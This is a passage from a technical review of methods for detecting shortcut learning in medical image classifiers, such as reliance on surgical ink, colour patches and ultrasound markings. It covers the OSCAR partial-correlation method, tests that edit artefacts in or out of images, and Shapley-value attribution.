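DINO had the lowest values throughout, so the training method affected the balance between object and background even though the design was the same. Kang and colleagues also conclude that correctly classified images generally have lower indices, but in the other two networks the average index was higher for correctly classified images. The maximum index in those two networks was lower for correctly classified images only when the objects were smaller. In the network trained on labelled images, for example, it was 0.88 for correct and 1.63 for misclassified images when the box covered up to 40 tokens, but 0.51 and 0.39 when it covered more than 120.

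The size of the object also biases the maximum index. If a box covers 20 of the 196 tokens, the most influential token would be outside it 90% of the time even if influence varied only by chance. The researchers consider the maximum index better at detecting shortcuts for small objects, but some of its high values for those objects probably arise because most tokens lie outside the box. The average index avoids this problem but becomes unstable when the mean influence inside the box is close to zero.

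A box also cannot distinguish useful context from a shortcut. In the network trained on labels, the space bar had the highest maximum index of any category among correctly classified images, at 4.99. The dataset has separate categories for space bars and typewriter keyboards, with almost identical photographs, so influence from the surrounding keys is unsurprising. Other high values came from watermarks, which are irrelevant to the category. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of the true shortcuts to check the indices against.

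For skin photographs, a box around the lesion would group ink, rulers and healthy skin together as everything outside it. Using only the tokens that contain ink would compare ink with the lesion directly, but tokens 16 pixels wide would include skin on both sides of a thin line. Removing one token at a time can also miss the influence of a long marking. If the remaining ink is enough to keep the melanoma score high, each ink token will have a small influence, even though removing them all would lower the score considerably.

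### Comparing three networks

Some shortcuts have no visible outline from which to draw a mask. One example is a patient's sex, which a network can recognise from a chest X-ray. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, look for such a shortcut by training another network to recognise it. If a diagnostic network relies on sex, its attribution should fall on some of the same places as that of a network trained to predict sex.

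Their method, OSCAR, uses three networks:

- The test model is the diagnostic network under examination.
- The attribute model predicts the suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex.
- The reference model makes the same diagnosis as the test model but learns from data in which the diagnosis is roughly balanced between the sexes.

Software produces an attribution map for each network and test image. It divides all the images into the same regions, using a grid, the outlines of an average image or an anatomical atlas. Within each image, it averages the attribution in each region and ranks the regions by that average. It then takes each region's median rank over all the images. These medians form the network's rank profile, which describes where its attribution usually falls.

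Correlating the test and attribute profiles directly would be misleading, because both networks might focus on the middle of the picture for innocent reasons. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation. It predicts each of the two profiles from the reference profile with a straight line, keeps the part that the line does not explain, and correlates what is left. Writing T for the test profile, A for the attribute profile, R for the reference profile and r for an ordinary correlation, the result is

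partial correlation = [r(T,A) − r(T,R) × r(A,R)] / √{[1 − r(T,R)²] × [1 − r(A,R)²]}

The next table shows how the same correlation between the test and attribute profiles can lead to different conclusions.

| r(T,A) | r(T,R) | r(A,R) | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.69 |

The reference model's tendencies explain most of the agreement in the top row. After accounting for them, much of the agreement in the bottom row remains, as one would expect if the test model used the attribute.

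*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, examined networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. It subtracted the reference ranks from the other two profiles and correlated the differences. With one network design, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 for two training sets skewed by sex, and 0.32 for one skewed by race. But subtracting the same numbers from two unrelated profiles makes them resemble each other. If all three profiles were independent and equally variable, the correlation would be about 0.5, so 0.59 is weak evidence. In a further test that allowed for this, only three of the six combinations of training set and network design passed. Using a fitted line instead of subtraction avoids this built-in correlation.

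OSCAR tests whether a partial correlation could be due to chance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and recalculating the correlation each time. It also resamples the test images 10,000 times to give a 95% interval. The shuffling probably makes weak correlations look too significant, because neighbouring regions usually have similar scores and shuffling destroys that similarity. Many of the experiments also used Grad-CAM, whose 7 by 7 grid was enlarged and divided into 256 regions, so the 256 scores are not independent.

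OSCAR also maps how much each region adds to the partial correlation. In their 2026 follow-up, Achara and colleagues note that a region can contribute positively because the test and attribute models both rank it lower than the reference model would predict. A bright region on the map may therefore be one that neither model uses heavily.

### Results on faces, X-rays and brain scans

Achara and colleagues first tested OSCAR on networks that they had deliberately biased. For faces and X-rays, they used the networks from their probe experiments that had been trained on only 25 images of each rare combination, such as blond men. The ranges in the table cover different ways of dividing the images into regions.

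| Images | Task | Suspected shortcut | Network | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Blond hair | Gender | ResNet50 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Faces | Blond hair | Gender | InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | ResNet50 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 3D ResNet50 | 0.89 |

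High values in biased networks are useful only if less biased networks score lower. The researchers therefore raised the share of rare combinations in the training images to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. As the balance improved, the partial correlation fell and accuracy on the worst combination rose. On X-rays, the ordinary correlation between the test and attribute profiles hardly changed, so comparing the two networks without a reference would have missed the improvement.

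The correlation fell towards zero for X-rays but became negative for faces. A network trained on fully balanced data would in effect be a second reference model, so the expected correlation is zero. Achara and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on where the cues are. Signs of gender occupy particular parts of a face, and a network that stops using them may consistently use other parts instead. Signs of sex in an X-ray may be spread more widely, partly because breast tissue casts a shadow. They acknowledge that this is a human explanation and that the networks may not work this way. The end of the curve for faces is also uncertain, because only 1,374 blond men were available for training and the last two steps called for 1,500 and 2,000.

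As a further check, the team used the maps to weaken the networks' internal features from regions linked to the shortcut and strengthen those from regions linked to the task. For ResNet50 on faces, this raised accuracy on the worst combination from 21% to 75%. When they shuffled the maps first, accuracy stayed at 21% on average, which is good evidence that the locations mattered. On X-rays, accuracy on the worst combination rose only from 26% to 30% with ResNet50 and fell from 35% to 33% with InceptionV3. A high partial correlation therefore does not guarantee that acting on the highlighted regions will reduce the bias.

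### When the artefact moves

OSCAR compares the same region across images, so the images must line up. Cropped faces do, and software can align brain scans to an atlas. Chest X-rays also line up approximately. Ink markings do not, because a doctor may draw them above one lesion and to the left of another.

The median makes OSCAR especially likely to miss artefacts that change position between photographs. Suppose each photograph is divided into a grid of 64 regions, and ink occupies one region chosen at random, which always ranks first. Any given region contains ink in only about one photograph in 64, so its median rank barely changes. The network could therefore rely on ink in every photograph without the rank profile clearly showing it. The zebra watermarks would cause a milder version of this problem, since each corner would have one in only a quarter of the watermarked pictures.

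A Segment Attribution Table uses named segments, so it puts all the watermarks in one row, wherever they appear. Hinns and Martens contrast this with Spectral Relevance Analysis, an older method that groups similar attribution maps and would probably put watermarks from different corners in separate groups.

In their follow-up, Achara and colleagues calculated the partial correlation within each image, then sorted the maps into a few recurring patterns. This preserves cues that appear in only some images. To test the patterns, they estimated each one's error rate on half the test images and used it to pick the riskiest 20% of the other half. A random 20% would account for about 20% of the errors. The images they picked accounted for about 60% of the errors for faces and, for skin lesions, 40% with a vision transformer and 32% with ResNet50.

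The shortcut in the skin experiment was the source of the photographs rather than ink. Most of the training melanomas came from one collection and most of the moles from another. Weakening the suspected shortcut regions inside the networks did not reliably reduce the accuracy gap between groups. The researchers suggest that the source affects colour, resolution and texture throughout the picture, so there may be no separate region to weaken. They note that their grid still depends on alignment, and they have not measured how much misalignment affects the results. Eight patterns could represent ink that usually appears in a few places, but not ink that can appear anywhere.

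### Finding a reference model

To train a good reference model, researchers need to know which images contain the artefact and have enough examples of every combination of artefact and diagnosis. In the brain-scan study, Achara and colleagues had too few Black patients to create a second training set skewed by race, and the contrast between the first skewed set and its reference was smaller than in the experiments on sex. For ink, the rarest combination also limits the size of a balanced set. If an archive has 5,000 melanomas but only 200 without ink, a set with equal numbers of inked and uninked melanomas can contain at most 400 different melanoma images.

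Balancing the numbers also doesn't guarantee that the network won't use the shortcut. Achara and colleagues (2026) reported the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups for both the biased and the balanced networks. On skin lesions, balancing reduced this gap from 25 to 11 percentage points for ResNet50 and from 38 to 14 for the vision transformer. On microscope images of lymph nodes, where the suspected shortcut was the hospital, it reduced ResNet50's gap only from 40 to 28. Part of the remaining gap may exist because some groups are harder to classify. But if the reference model still uses the shortcut, the partial correlation will treat some of that use as normal and may understate the test model's reliance on it.

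Other differences between the networks can have the opposite effect. If the reference model was trained on fewer images, it may be less accurate and rely on different parts of the lesion, and researchers could mistake this for an effect of ink. Training both networks on the same number of images, with the same design and several random starting points, makes the comparison fairer. Outsiders often cannot do this for a commercial product with private training data, such as the classifier in the original ink experiment.

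## Removing, replacing or adding the region

Outsiders can still run an editing test on a commercial product, because they need only some photographs and the classifier's outputs. For ink, the effect in one photograph is

effect = f(photograph with ink) − f(photograph without ink)

where f is the melanoma score. If the original photograph has ink, the researchers remove it to get the other version. If it has none, they add some. Either way, a positive effect means that ink raises the score.

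Here are invented scores for four moles, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Mole | Score without ink | Score with ink | Effect | Does the diagnosis flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 | No |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.10 | Yes |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 | No |
| D | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 | No |

The mean effect is 0.10. The mean absolute effect, calculated without the minus sign for mole C, is 0.125. The flip rate is 25%, because ink changes one diagnosis in four.

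Mole A's score changes twice as much as mole B's, but only B's classification flips, because B's score started close to the threshold. Flips matter most to patients, but counting them can miss a weak dependence that the mean effect would reveal. The mean absolute effect captures changes in both directions but, like absolute attribution scores, also includes noise.

### Coloured patches on benign lesions

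Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, tested both removing and adding coloured patches, which serve as colour calibration charts. They used ISIC photographs of 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant lesions. The patches appeared in 8,973 of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. They trained a standard convolutional network on 80% of the photographs and kept the rest for testing. The network classified a lesion as malignant if it gave that class a probability above 0.4.

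The team removed patches with an inpainting model, a network that fills a masked area with pixels that fit the surroundings. They trained it on photographs without patches so that it would fill the gap with skin. The available masks sometimes missed part of a patch, and the model might have used the leftover colour to restore the patch. The team therefore enlarged the masks before inpainting.

The researchers cut patches out of benign photographs and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded the photographs in which a patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492.

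They then inpainted every patch in the training images, trained a second network on the result and repeated both tests.

| Edit | Network | Mean absolute change in probability | Images that moved towards the wrong class | Diagnoses that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from benign images | Original | 0.268 | 99.7% | 21.1% |
| Patch removed from benign images | Retrained | 0.044 | 40.4% | 0.6% |
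| Patch inserted into malignant images | Original | 0.462 | 98.9% | 69.5% |
| Patch inserted into malignant images | Retrained | 0.206 | 93.4% | 33.5% |

Inserting patches cut the original network's sensitivity from 88.6% to 19.1%, a fall of 69.5 percentage points. Nauta and colleagues describe the 69.5% as a share of the malignant images that the network had first classified correctly, but it equals the fall in sensitivity, so it is a share of all 361 malignant images. With patches inserted, the network misclassified about 78% of the malignant images it had first classified correctly.

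The retrained network had seen no patches while learning to diagnose, yet inserting one still flipped a third of its diagnoses. Nauta and colleagues inpainted the same areas of the malignant photographs to check whether the patches had this effect by hiding useful skin. The scores fell much less than they had with patches, so the patches themselves were responsible. The researchers suggest that the network reacted unpredictably because patches were unfamiliar to it. If the original network was equally sensitive to unfamiliar objects, about half of its flips would have happened even without a learned shortcut.

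Retraining may have introduced a new shortcut, even though the retrained network's tiny response to removing the patches suggests that it no longer relied on them. Inpainted areas appeared in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones, so the network could have learned to treat traces of inpainting as a sign of a benign lesion. The team considered this and saw little evidence for it. As a check, they inpainted random areas of test photographs that had never had a patch. This should have made almost no difference, but the results give some reason to doubt the team's conclusion.

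| Network | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.2% | 87.0% | 53.7% | 55.9% |
| Retrained | 86.8% | 79.3% | 58.6% | 63.2% |

Both networks' predictions shifted towards "benign", and the retrained network's shifted about twice as far. Some of the shift has other causes, since the random areas sometimes covered part of a lesion or a ruler. But those causes affected both networks, so the larger shift in the retrained one is consistent with a weak inpainting shortcut.

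### Why removal and insertion can disagree

In tests on the same network, removing a patch flipped 21% of diagnoses and inserting one flipped 70%. One reason is that the same change in logit can change the probability by different amounts. Suppose a patch always lowers the malignant logit by 2. A benign lesion with a patch might have a logit of −4, which is a probability of 0.02. Removing the patch raises the logit to −2 and the probability to 0.12, still far below the threshold of 0.4. A malignant lesion without a patch might have a logit of 1.5, which is a probability of 0.82. Adding the patch lowers the logit to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, which flips the diagnosis. Measuring effects in logits avoids this distortion, because the patch changes the logit by 2 in both photographs but changes the probability by 0.10 in one and 0.44 in the other.

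The two tests also use different photographs. The original network correctly classified 53.7% of the benign test images without patches, but 78.8% of those whose patches the team had inpainted. As Nauta and colleagues note, lesions photographed with a patch were therefore probably easier to recognise as benign. Removing patches from harder lesions might have changed the network's prediction more often.

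Removing an artefact also leaves in place the other image features that usually accompany it. If one clinic uses both patches and a particular camera, inpainting the patch leaves the camera's colours, which may be enough to keep the prediction benign. Inserting a patch into another image does not add those colours.

Removing the artefact is the better test of how much a network's current results depend on it. Inserting it can show how the network would respond to a combination missing from a skewed archive, such as the artefact beside a melanoma, which nobody can test with the archive's unedited photographs.

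### What to put in the region's place

Removing ink usually means putting something else in its place, and every replacement can change the output for reasons unrelated to the ink.

| Edit | What it does | What else may change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | Cuts away the part of the frame with the artefact | The lesion fills more of the picture, or loses its edge |
| Constant colour | Covers the region in black, grey or an average colour | The flat shape looks unnatural and shows where the artefact was |
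| Blur | Smooths the region | Texture disappears, but colour and large shapes remain |
| Interpolation | Fills the region from the pixels around it | Large areas look smeared |
| Neural inpainting | Generates plausible content for the region | The generator leaves traces or invents new objects |
| Diffusion editing | Generates a new version of the picture | Skin or colour outside the region may change too |
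| Pasting | Adds an artefact from another picture | The edges and lighting look wrong, and the artefact covers skin |

Hinns and Martens (2024) argue in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* that the right edit depends on the region. Blurring snow or still water changes little, but blurring fur destroys its texture, which convolutional networks tend to rely on. Blurring a watermark may leave it recognisable. A blurred purple ink line is still a purple smudge, so a small effect on the classifier's output could mean only that the edit failed to remove the cue.

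Generated replacements can fail in less predictable ways. When Hinns and Martens used an inpainting model to replace the water around a boat with grass, the model also altered the passengers' faces and added text across the grass. If the classifier's prediction then changed, the loss of the water might not be the reason. They found that distortions were minimal when the region was small and the inpainting model received no text instruction. Ink markings are often small, but a dark border around the whole picture is not.

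Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, compared six replacements on the same scans. They trained networks to recognise whether a scan showed the standard view of a fetus's head, abdomen or thigh bone, or something else. Clinicians had put text and calipers (marks for measuring a body part) on many of the scans. Either could reveal the answer, because the text may name the view and each body part has its own pattern of calipers.

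The researchers edited the training images and trained a new network each time. Retraining shows whether a network learns something more useful once the artefact is gone, while editing test images measures how an existing network responds. The table gives average accuracy over ten selections of training data, when all the original training images had markings.

| Replacement for the markings | Test scans with markings | Test scans without markings | Scans from another country, without markings |
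|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Black boxes | 96.3% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Random noise | 95.8% | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Interpolation | 96.1% | 93.7% | 80.3% |
| Fast marching, another way of filling from nearby pixels | 96.7% | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| U-Net, a neural network | 96.5% | 93.8% | 79.4% |
| GAN, a neural network for removing text | 95.9% | 92.7% | 80.4% |

With no replacement, accuracy was 11 points lower on scans without markings than on scans with them. Some of this gap reflects scan quality, because clinicians mark the clearest scans. The average quality score for heads was 3.8 out of 10 with markings and 2.9 without. Every replacement raised accuracy on the unmarked scans by at least six points, and scan quality cannot explain that gain because the test scans stayed the same.

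Black boxes did worst of the six. They hide the text but leave its position and the layout of the calipers visible, so a network can still learn from these cues. The neural networks did no better than simple interpolation. Mikolaj and colleagues suggest this is because the networks regenerate the entire image, while the simple methods replace only the marked parts. The U-Net was also unlikely to beat interpolation because the researchers had trained it to reproduce interpolated images.

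None of the replacements significantly improved accuracy on the foreign scans. When the researchers added unmarked scans to the training data, all six replacements lowered accuracy on the foreign scans, from 84.7% to between 80.9% and 83.1%, and the fall was significant for black boxes and the U-Net. The foreign scans also differed in other ways, including the stage of pregnancy. Removing a shortcut therefore doesn't guarantee better results elsewhere, and the edit itself may do harm.

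### Adding artefacts

The most natural way to add ink is to draw it on the patient and take another photograph. The ink looks realistic, but the new photograph may differ from the first in other ways. Ink can also be added digitally, though it may look artificial. *Skin Deep Unlearning* reports that the marked images in the original ink experiment included both kinds.

Computer graphics can avoid both problems, but the skin is artificial. In *OASIS*, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2026) built three-dimensional models of skin and rendered them with and without rulers, colour charts, dark frames, hair and prominent blood vessels. Because each artefact is part of the modelled scene, it is lit in the same way as the skin. The software also produces an exact mask. In a comparison, the rendered dark frames blended into the skin more smoothly than those that earlier researchers had added directly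 to photographs.

Sizikova and colleagues then used the rendered pairs to train a diffusion model to edit real photographs. A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Before this training, the model could not produce the artefacts. Afterwards, it added all five convincingly and removed frames, hair and blood vessels well, but removed rulers and colour charts poorly. With such a model, an insertion test for rulers would be more trustworthy than a removal test. The researchers did not test diagnosis, because no biopsy can establish what a synthetic lesion is.

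*A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations* (Jin and Ghassemi, 2025) tests melanoma classifiers on controlled pairs of images, created by using diffusion to add one kind of artefact at a time. Across three public collections, the classifiers were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to the other artefacts. This supports the original ink and ruler experiments, which added the artefacts in a different way. It also suggests which artefacts to check first when only a few can be checked.

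Classifiers trained on only the lesion or only the background did worse than those trained on whole images. The background therefore helps, but some of that help may come from shortcuts. Adding one artefact at a time can reveal these shortcuts, at least for the artefacts that researchers think to add.

A model's response to ink may also depend on how people use the model. OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct is a multimodal model that takes pictures and text together and answers in words. Four purple dots, placed at random on generated pictures of skin without a lesion, made it more likely to complete a sentence about the picture with "malignant". This happened for both light and dark skin when the model received only the picture and a text prompt. When the prompt also contained 16 labelled photographs as examples, it happened only for dark skin. Testing the model with only one of these prompts would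 have missed this difference.

The dots were all the same colour, so the result doesn't show whether the model associated them with surgical ink or would have responded to any dark spots. On skin without a lesion, a dark spot could look like one. The test also measured only the probability of the word "malignant". If the dots made "benign" more likely too, the model's preference between the two answers might not have changed. Testing green dots and comparing the probabilities of the two words would resolve both doubts.

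### Checking the edit itself

An edit can change more of an image than intended. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) measured this for medical features instead of artefacts. The researchers trained a diffusion model to generate images of skin lesions from seven numbers, one for each feature on a dermatologists' checklist. Raising one number from 0 to 1, with the others and the starting noise held constant, should change only that feature.

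A separate network, trained on experts' labels, checked the generated images. Turning up irregular pigmentation raised the network's pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations and its score for a blue-white veil by 7.2, so a classifier that responded to this edit might have been responding to the veil. It might also have been responding to overall colour. Changing only the target colour of the image moved the classifiers' melanoma logits by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, while the full pigmentation edit raised them by 2.77. A later analysis attributed only 3% to 18% of the pigmentation effect to the veil, but the changes the researchers could measure explained less than a third of the variation in the logits.

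Rahman and colleagues also ran their edits on 18 networks trained with shuffled diagnoses. These networks could not have learned what melanoma looks like, but 11 of them still responded most to the pigmentation edit. A standard significance test on individual networks flagged 13% of the combinations of edit and starting image as positive effects. To allow for differences in scale, the team divided each response by the spread of that network's logits on real photographs. The average pigmentation effect was 1.01 in six melanoma classifiers and 0.23 in the shuffled networks. This roughly fourfold difference is stronger evidence than a small P-value for one network.

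A test should also find an effect when there is one. The team trained 16 networks to recognise a single feature, using pairs of images that differed in that feature but were similar in the other six. The edits identified the right feature in all 16. An earlier attempt had failed because the images with the most veil differed even more in their blood vessels, and the network had apparently learned to recognise the vessels.

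Both checks would suit an ink study. The scores of a network trained to detect ink should change a lot when researchers erase the ink. If they don't, the edit has probably left the ink recognisable. A network trained on shuffled diagnoses shows how much scores change when the network has learned nothing about melanoma. Nauta and colleagues' random inpainting serves a similar purpose within a single network, by showing how much scores change when there is no artefact to remove.

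### Choosing the denominator

Hinns and Martens (2024) summarise prediction changes across a whole dataset in what they call a counterfactual frequency table. A segmentation model divides each image into named regions, and software edits one region at a time. An edited image is a counterfactual if its prediction differs from the original's. The table counts how often editing a region with each name produces a counterfactual.

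The test used photographs of horses and zebras, with watermarks added to 10% of the horse images in the training set, or about 5% of all training images. The same flips gave two very different rankings.

| Region | Flips as a share of all images | Flips as a share of images where the software detected the region |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Grass | 4.6% | 15% or less |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |

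Watermarks rank seventh by the first measure, below horses, people, sky, fences, trees and grass, but top by the second. They rank low by the first measure because they are rare, even though removing one often changes the answer. The software detected a watermark in about 4.9% of the images (1.2% divided by 24.5%), close to the true 5%.

As with region scores, counting images without the region makes the result depend on how common the region is. If ink appears in 2.5% of photographs, at most 2.5% of all images can flip, so the effect would look negligible even if every inked photograph flipped.

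A third option is to divide by the total number of flips. Hinns and Martens did this for photographs of rowing boats, replacing rivers and seas with grass. Rivers accounted for 55.1% of the flips and seas for 44.9%, although replacing a river caused a flip less often (68.8% of the time) than replacing a sea (71.5%). Rivers probably seem more important when measured by share of flips because the software found more of them.

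Small counts are another problem. The researchers listed the second kind of percentage only for regions found in at least 20 images, but with 20 images a single flip changes the percentage by five points. In another test, they divided the watermark flips by corner and found slightly more on the left, with 29.6%, 25.9%, 22.2% and 22.2% in the four corners. Those figures match 8, 7, 6 and 6 flips out of 27, so the difference could easily be chance.

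The watermark's first place is also hard to interpret. Banners came second, at 23.8%, although nobody had planted a banner shortcut. The researchers inpainted the watermarks but blurred most other regions, so the two figures reflect different edits as well as different regions. A fairer comparison would use the same edit for both, or inpaint random areas of similar size to measure how many flips inpainting causes by itself.

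### What an edit can settle

If an edit changes only the ink in a photograph and the classifier's output changes, the classifier depends on the ink in that photograph. No attribution method can establish this with the same certainty, because different methods can score the same pixels differently. Adding ink to photographs that have none can also reveal that a classifier treats the absence of ink as evidence. A region score cannot show this, because there is no ink region to score.

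Replacing a region can also show which of its properties matters. Hinns and Martens gave each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 its own background colour and trained a network on the images. An attribution map could show that the network used the background, but not which property of it. When they changed each background to the next digit's colour, the prediction changed every time. The same approach could show whether a melanoma classifier responds to the colour of an ink marking or to its shape.

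Editing and attribution give the same number when integrated gradients uses the inpainted photograph as its baseline. In that case, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every pixel outside the mask, so the ink pixels receive all the attribution. Their scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the effect of removing the ink. A black baseline can give a quite different total.

An editing test alone cannot show that a classifier learned a shortcut. Nauta and colleagues' retrained network responded to patches that were absent from its training data, so a response may reflect unfamiliarity. *Representation Is Not Reliance* addresses this by combining several kinds of evidence. It traced small visual patterns through a network trained on biased data and found that weakening them changed how much the predictions relied on them. The same patterns were still distinguishable inside a network trained without the bias, so finding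 a pattern encoded in a network does not prove that the network uses it. Comparing how biased and unbiased networks respond to the same edit gives stronger evidence of a learned shortcut than either response alone.

A small effect is also hard to interpret, because the edit may have left part of the cue behind, or a ruler elsewhere in the image may keep the score high after the ink is removed.

Estimating how many mistakes a clinic will see requires knowing how often patches appear there as well as the flip rate. At a flip rate of 69.5%, the classifier would miss about 1.4 extra melanomas in every 100 if 2% of the clinic's melanomas had a coloured patch beside them, and about 70 if all of them did. It would be equally dependent on the patch in both cases.

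## Sharing credit between an artefact and the lesion

The effect of ink can depend on what else is in the photograph. A classifier might respond strongly to purple lines around a dark lesion but barely to the same lines on bare skin. Researchers can check this by making four versions of one photograph, with and without the ink and with and without the lesion. Here are invented melanoma scores for the four versions.

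| | No ink | Ink |
|---|---|---|
| No lesion | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lesion | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Removing the ink from the full photograph lowers the score by 0.50, but adding the same ink to bare skin raises it by only 0.20. Similarly, the lesion raises the score by 0.30 without ink and by 0.60 with it.

The full photograph scores 0.80 more than bare skin. The two removal effects add up to 1.10, which is too much, and the two addition effects add up to 0.50, which is too little. The discrepancy comes from an interaction, the extra score that appears only when ink and lesion are together:

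0.90 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.30

Adding up the effects of removing the ink and the lesion separately counts their 0.30 interaction twice, while adding up the effects of inserting each one alone leaves it out. The interaction remains in logits, where ink adds 1.35 on bare skin and 2.60 beside the lesion, so it is not just an effect of the probability scale.

Winkler and colleagues always drew their ink around a lesion, so their experiment could not show what ink does by itself. Results on chest X-rays show how much the choice of edit can matter. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on complete X-rays to recognise five conditions, then tested them on images with the lungs masked out and images showing only the lungs. For every condition, the networks did better without the lungs than with the lungs alone. For three conditions, their AUROC on the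 lungs alone was near or below 0.5.

The networks may still have used the lungs. They did much better when the visible area was a box around the lungs, which includes nearby tissue. They may have needed the lungs and their surroundings together, or the sharp edge of the mask may have worsened their performance.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are regions and the payoff is the classifier's score. Let v(S) be the score when only the regions in the set S are visible and some filler covers the rest. With n regions, the Shapley value of region i is

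φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, |S| is the number of regions in S, and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. If the regions are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the change in the score when region i appears, averaged over all possible orders.

Two regions can be added in two orders. Ink adds 0.20 if it is added first and 0.50 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The lesion adds 0.30 or 0.60, so its value is 0.45. The two values sum to 0.80, the whole difference between the full photograph and bare skin, and each includes half of the interaction.

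Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, list four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- The shares add up to the total change in output, which is completeness applied to regions.
- Two regions with the same effect in every combination get equal shares.
- A region that changes nothing in any combination gets zero.
- If two models' outputs are added together, each region's shares add up too.

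These conditions justify splitting the interaction equally, but 0.35 is not the effect of any edit, since no two of the four pictures differ by that amount because of ink.

### The number of combinations

An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of visible regions. Two regions have 4 combinations, ten have 1,024, and 64 have more than 10¹⁹. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) divides a picture into 247 regions, far too many for an exact calculation.

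The usual solution is to sample random orders. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) cut each image into 64 patches and used 100 random orders, which gave 6,400 changes in output per image. In the ink example, 100 orders would usually put the estimate within 0.03 of the true 0.35. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) saves more time by combining each segment only with segments that touch it or show the same concept, but it may miss interactions between other segments.

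Sampling is unnecessary when the players are a few named regions, because every combination can be tested. Ink, ruler, lesion and remaining skin, for example, have only 16 combinations. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 samples for about nine organs, which took about an hour per scan. Nine organs have 512 combinations, so testing them all would have taken about half as long and left no sampling error.

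### What fills a hidden region

Shapley values depend heavily on the filler because most combinations hide several regions at once. *LCE* (2024) gives an example from ultrasound, where benign tumours look much like black blocks. The network gave a completely black image a 96% probability of being benign. If it gave a real benign image 98%, the Shapley values of all the regions would add up to only two percentage points, however much the network relied on the tumour.

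Researchers fill in hidden regions differently for different images. Brioso and colleagues gave hidden parts of a CT scan the density of air, and *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* used the average of 50 random pictures. For ink, inpainted skin looks more natural than either. However, a melanoma classifier has usually been trained only on photographs with lesions, so its score for bare skin may be arbitrary. If that score were 0.20 instead of 0.10, ink's Shapley value would drop from 0.35 to 0.30. Removing ink from the full photograph would still lower the score by 0.50, because that comparison does not use the picture of bare skin.

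### Splitting a region changes everyone's share

Suppose the ink consists of two separate marks and the software treats each as a player. The scores with all the ink or none of it are the same as before, so only the effect of a single mark is new.

| Players | Ink in total | Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| All ink as one region | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Two marks, and one has the full effect | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Two marks, and one alone has no effect | 0.40 | 0.40 |

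In the middle row, the lesion is more likely to appear after some ink, so it gets credit for the interaction more often. In the bottom row, it gets that credit only if it appears after both marks. The lesion's share changes even though the lesion and the classifier stay the same.

*groupShapley* (2021) notes that the values of a group's parts do not usually add up to the group's value as a single player. Computing Shapley values for small patches and summing them inside the ink mask may therefore give a different answer from treating the ink as one region. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) accordingly defines a group's value relative to a chosen division of all the players.

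Attributions for tabular data have a related problem. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that sorting a continuous variable into bands can substantially change its estimated Shapley importance, even with the same trained classifier. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a follow-up test, reports that such regrouping changed at most 5.8% of predictions but materially changed the attribution for most cases. It also measures how much the scores vary from random sampling alone. An ink study that compares two ways of dividing the picture needs to measure this variation too.

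The Owen value, which Zhou and colleagues use, reduces the problem by keeping the members of a group next to each other in every order. The two ink marks are then always adjacent, so their total stays at 0.35 however the software splits them. The result still depends on how the parts are grouped. Zhou and colleagues build nested groups from the edges in the picture because fixed rectangles and clusters of similar colour can cut through objects. They report that their attributions are more accurate than those of seven related methods.

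They also argue that ordinary Shapley values give no credit to a pixel whose neighbours carry the same information. This is not true of exact Shapley values, because the pixel gets credit in the orders where it is added before those neighbours. For example, two interchangeable ink marks get 0.15 each.

### Explain Any Concept

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to choose the players. SAM outlines the objects in a picture without needing a list of categories.

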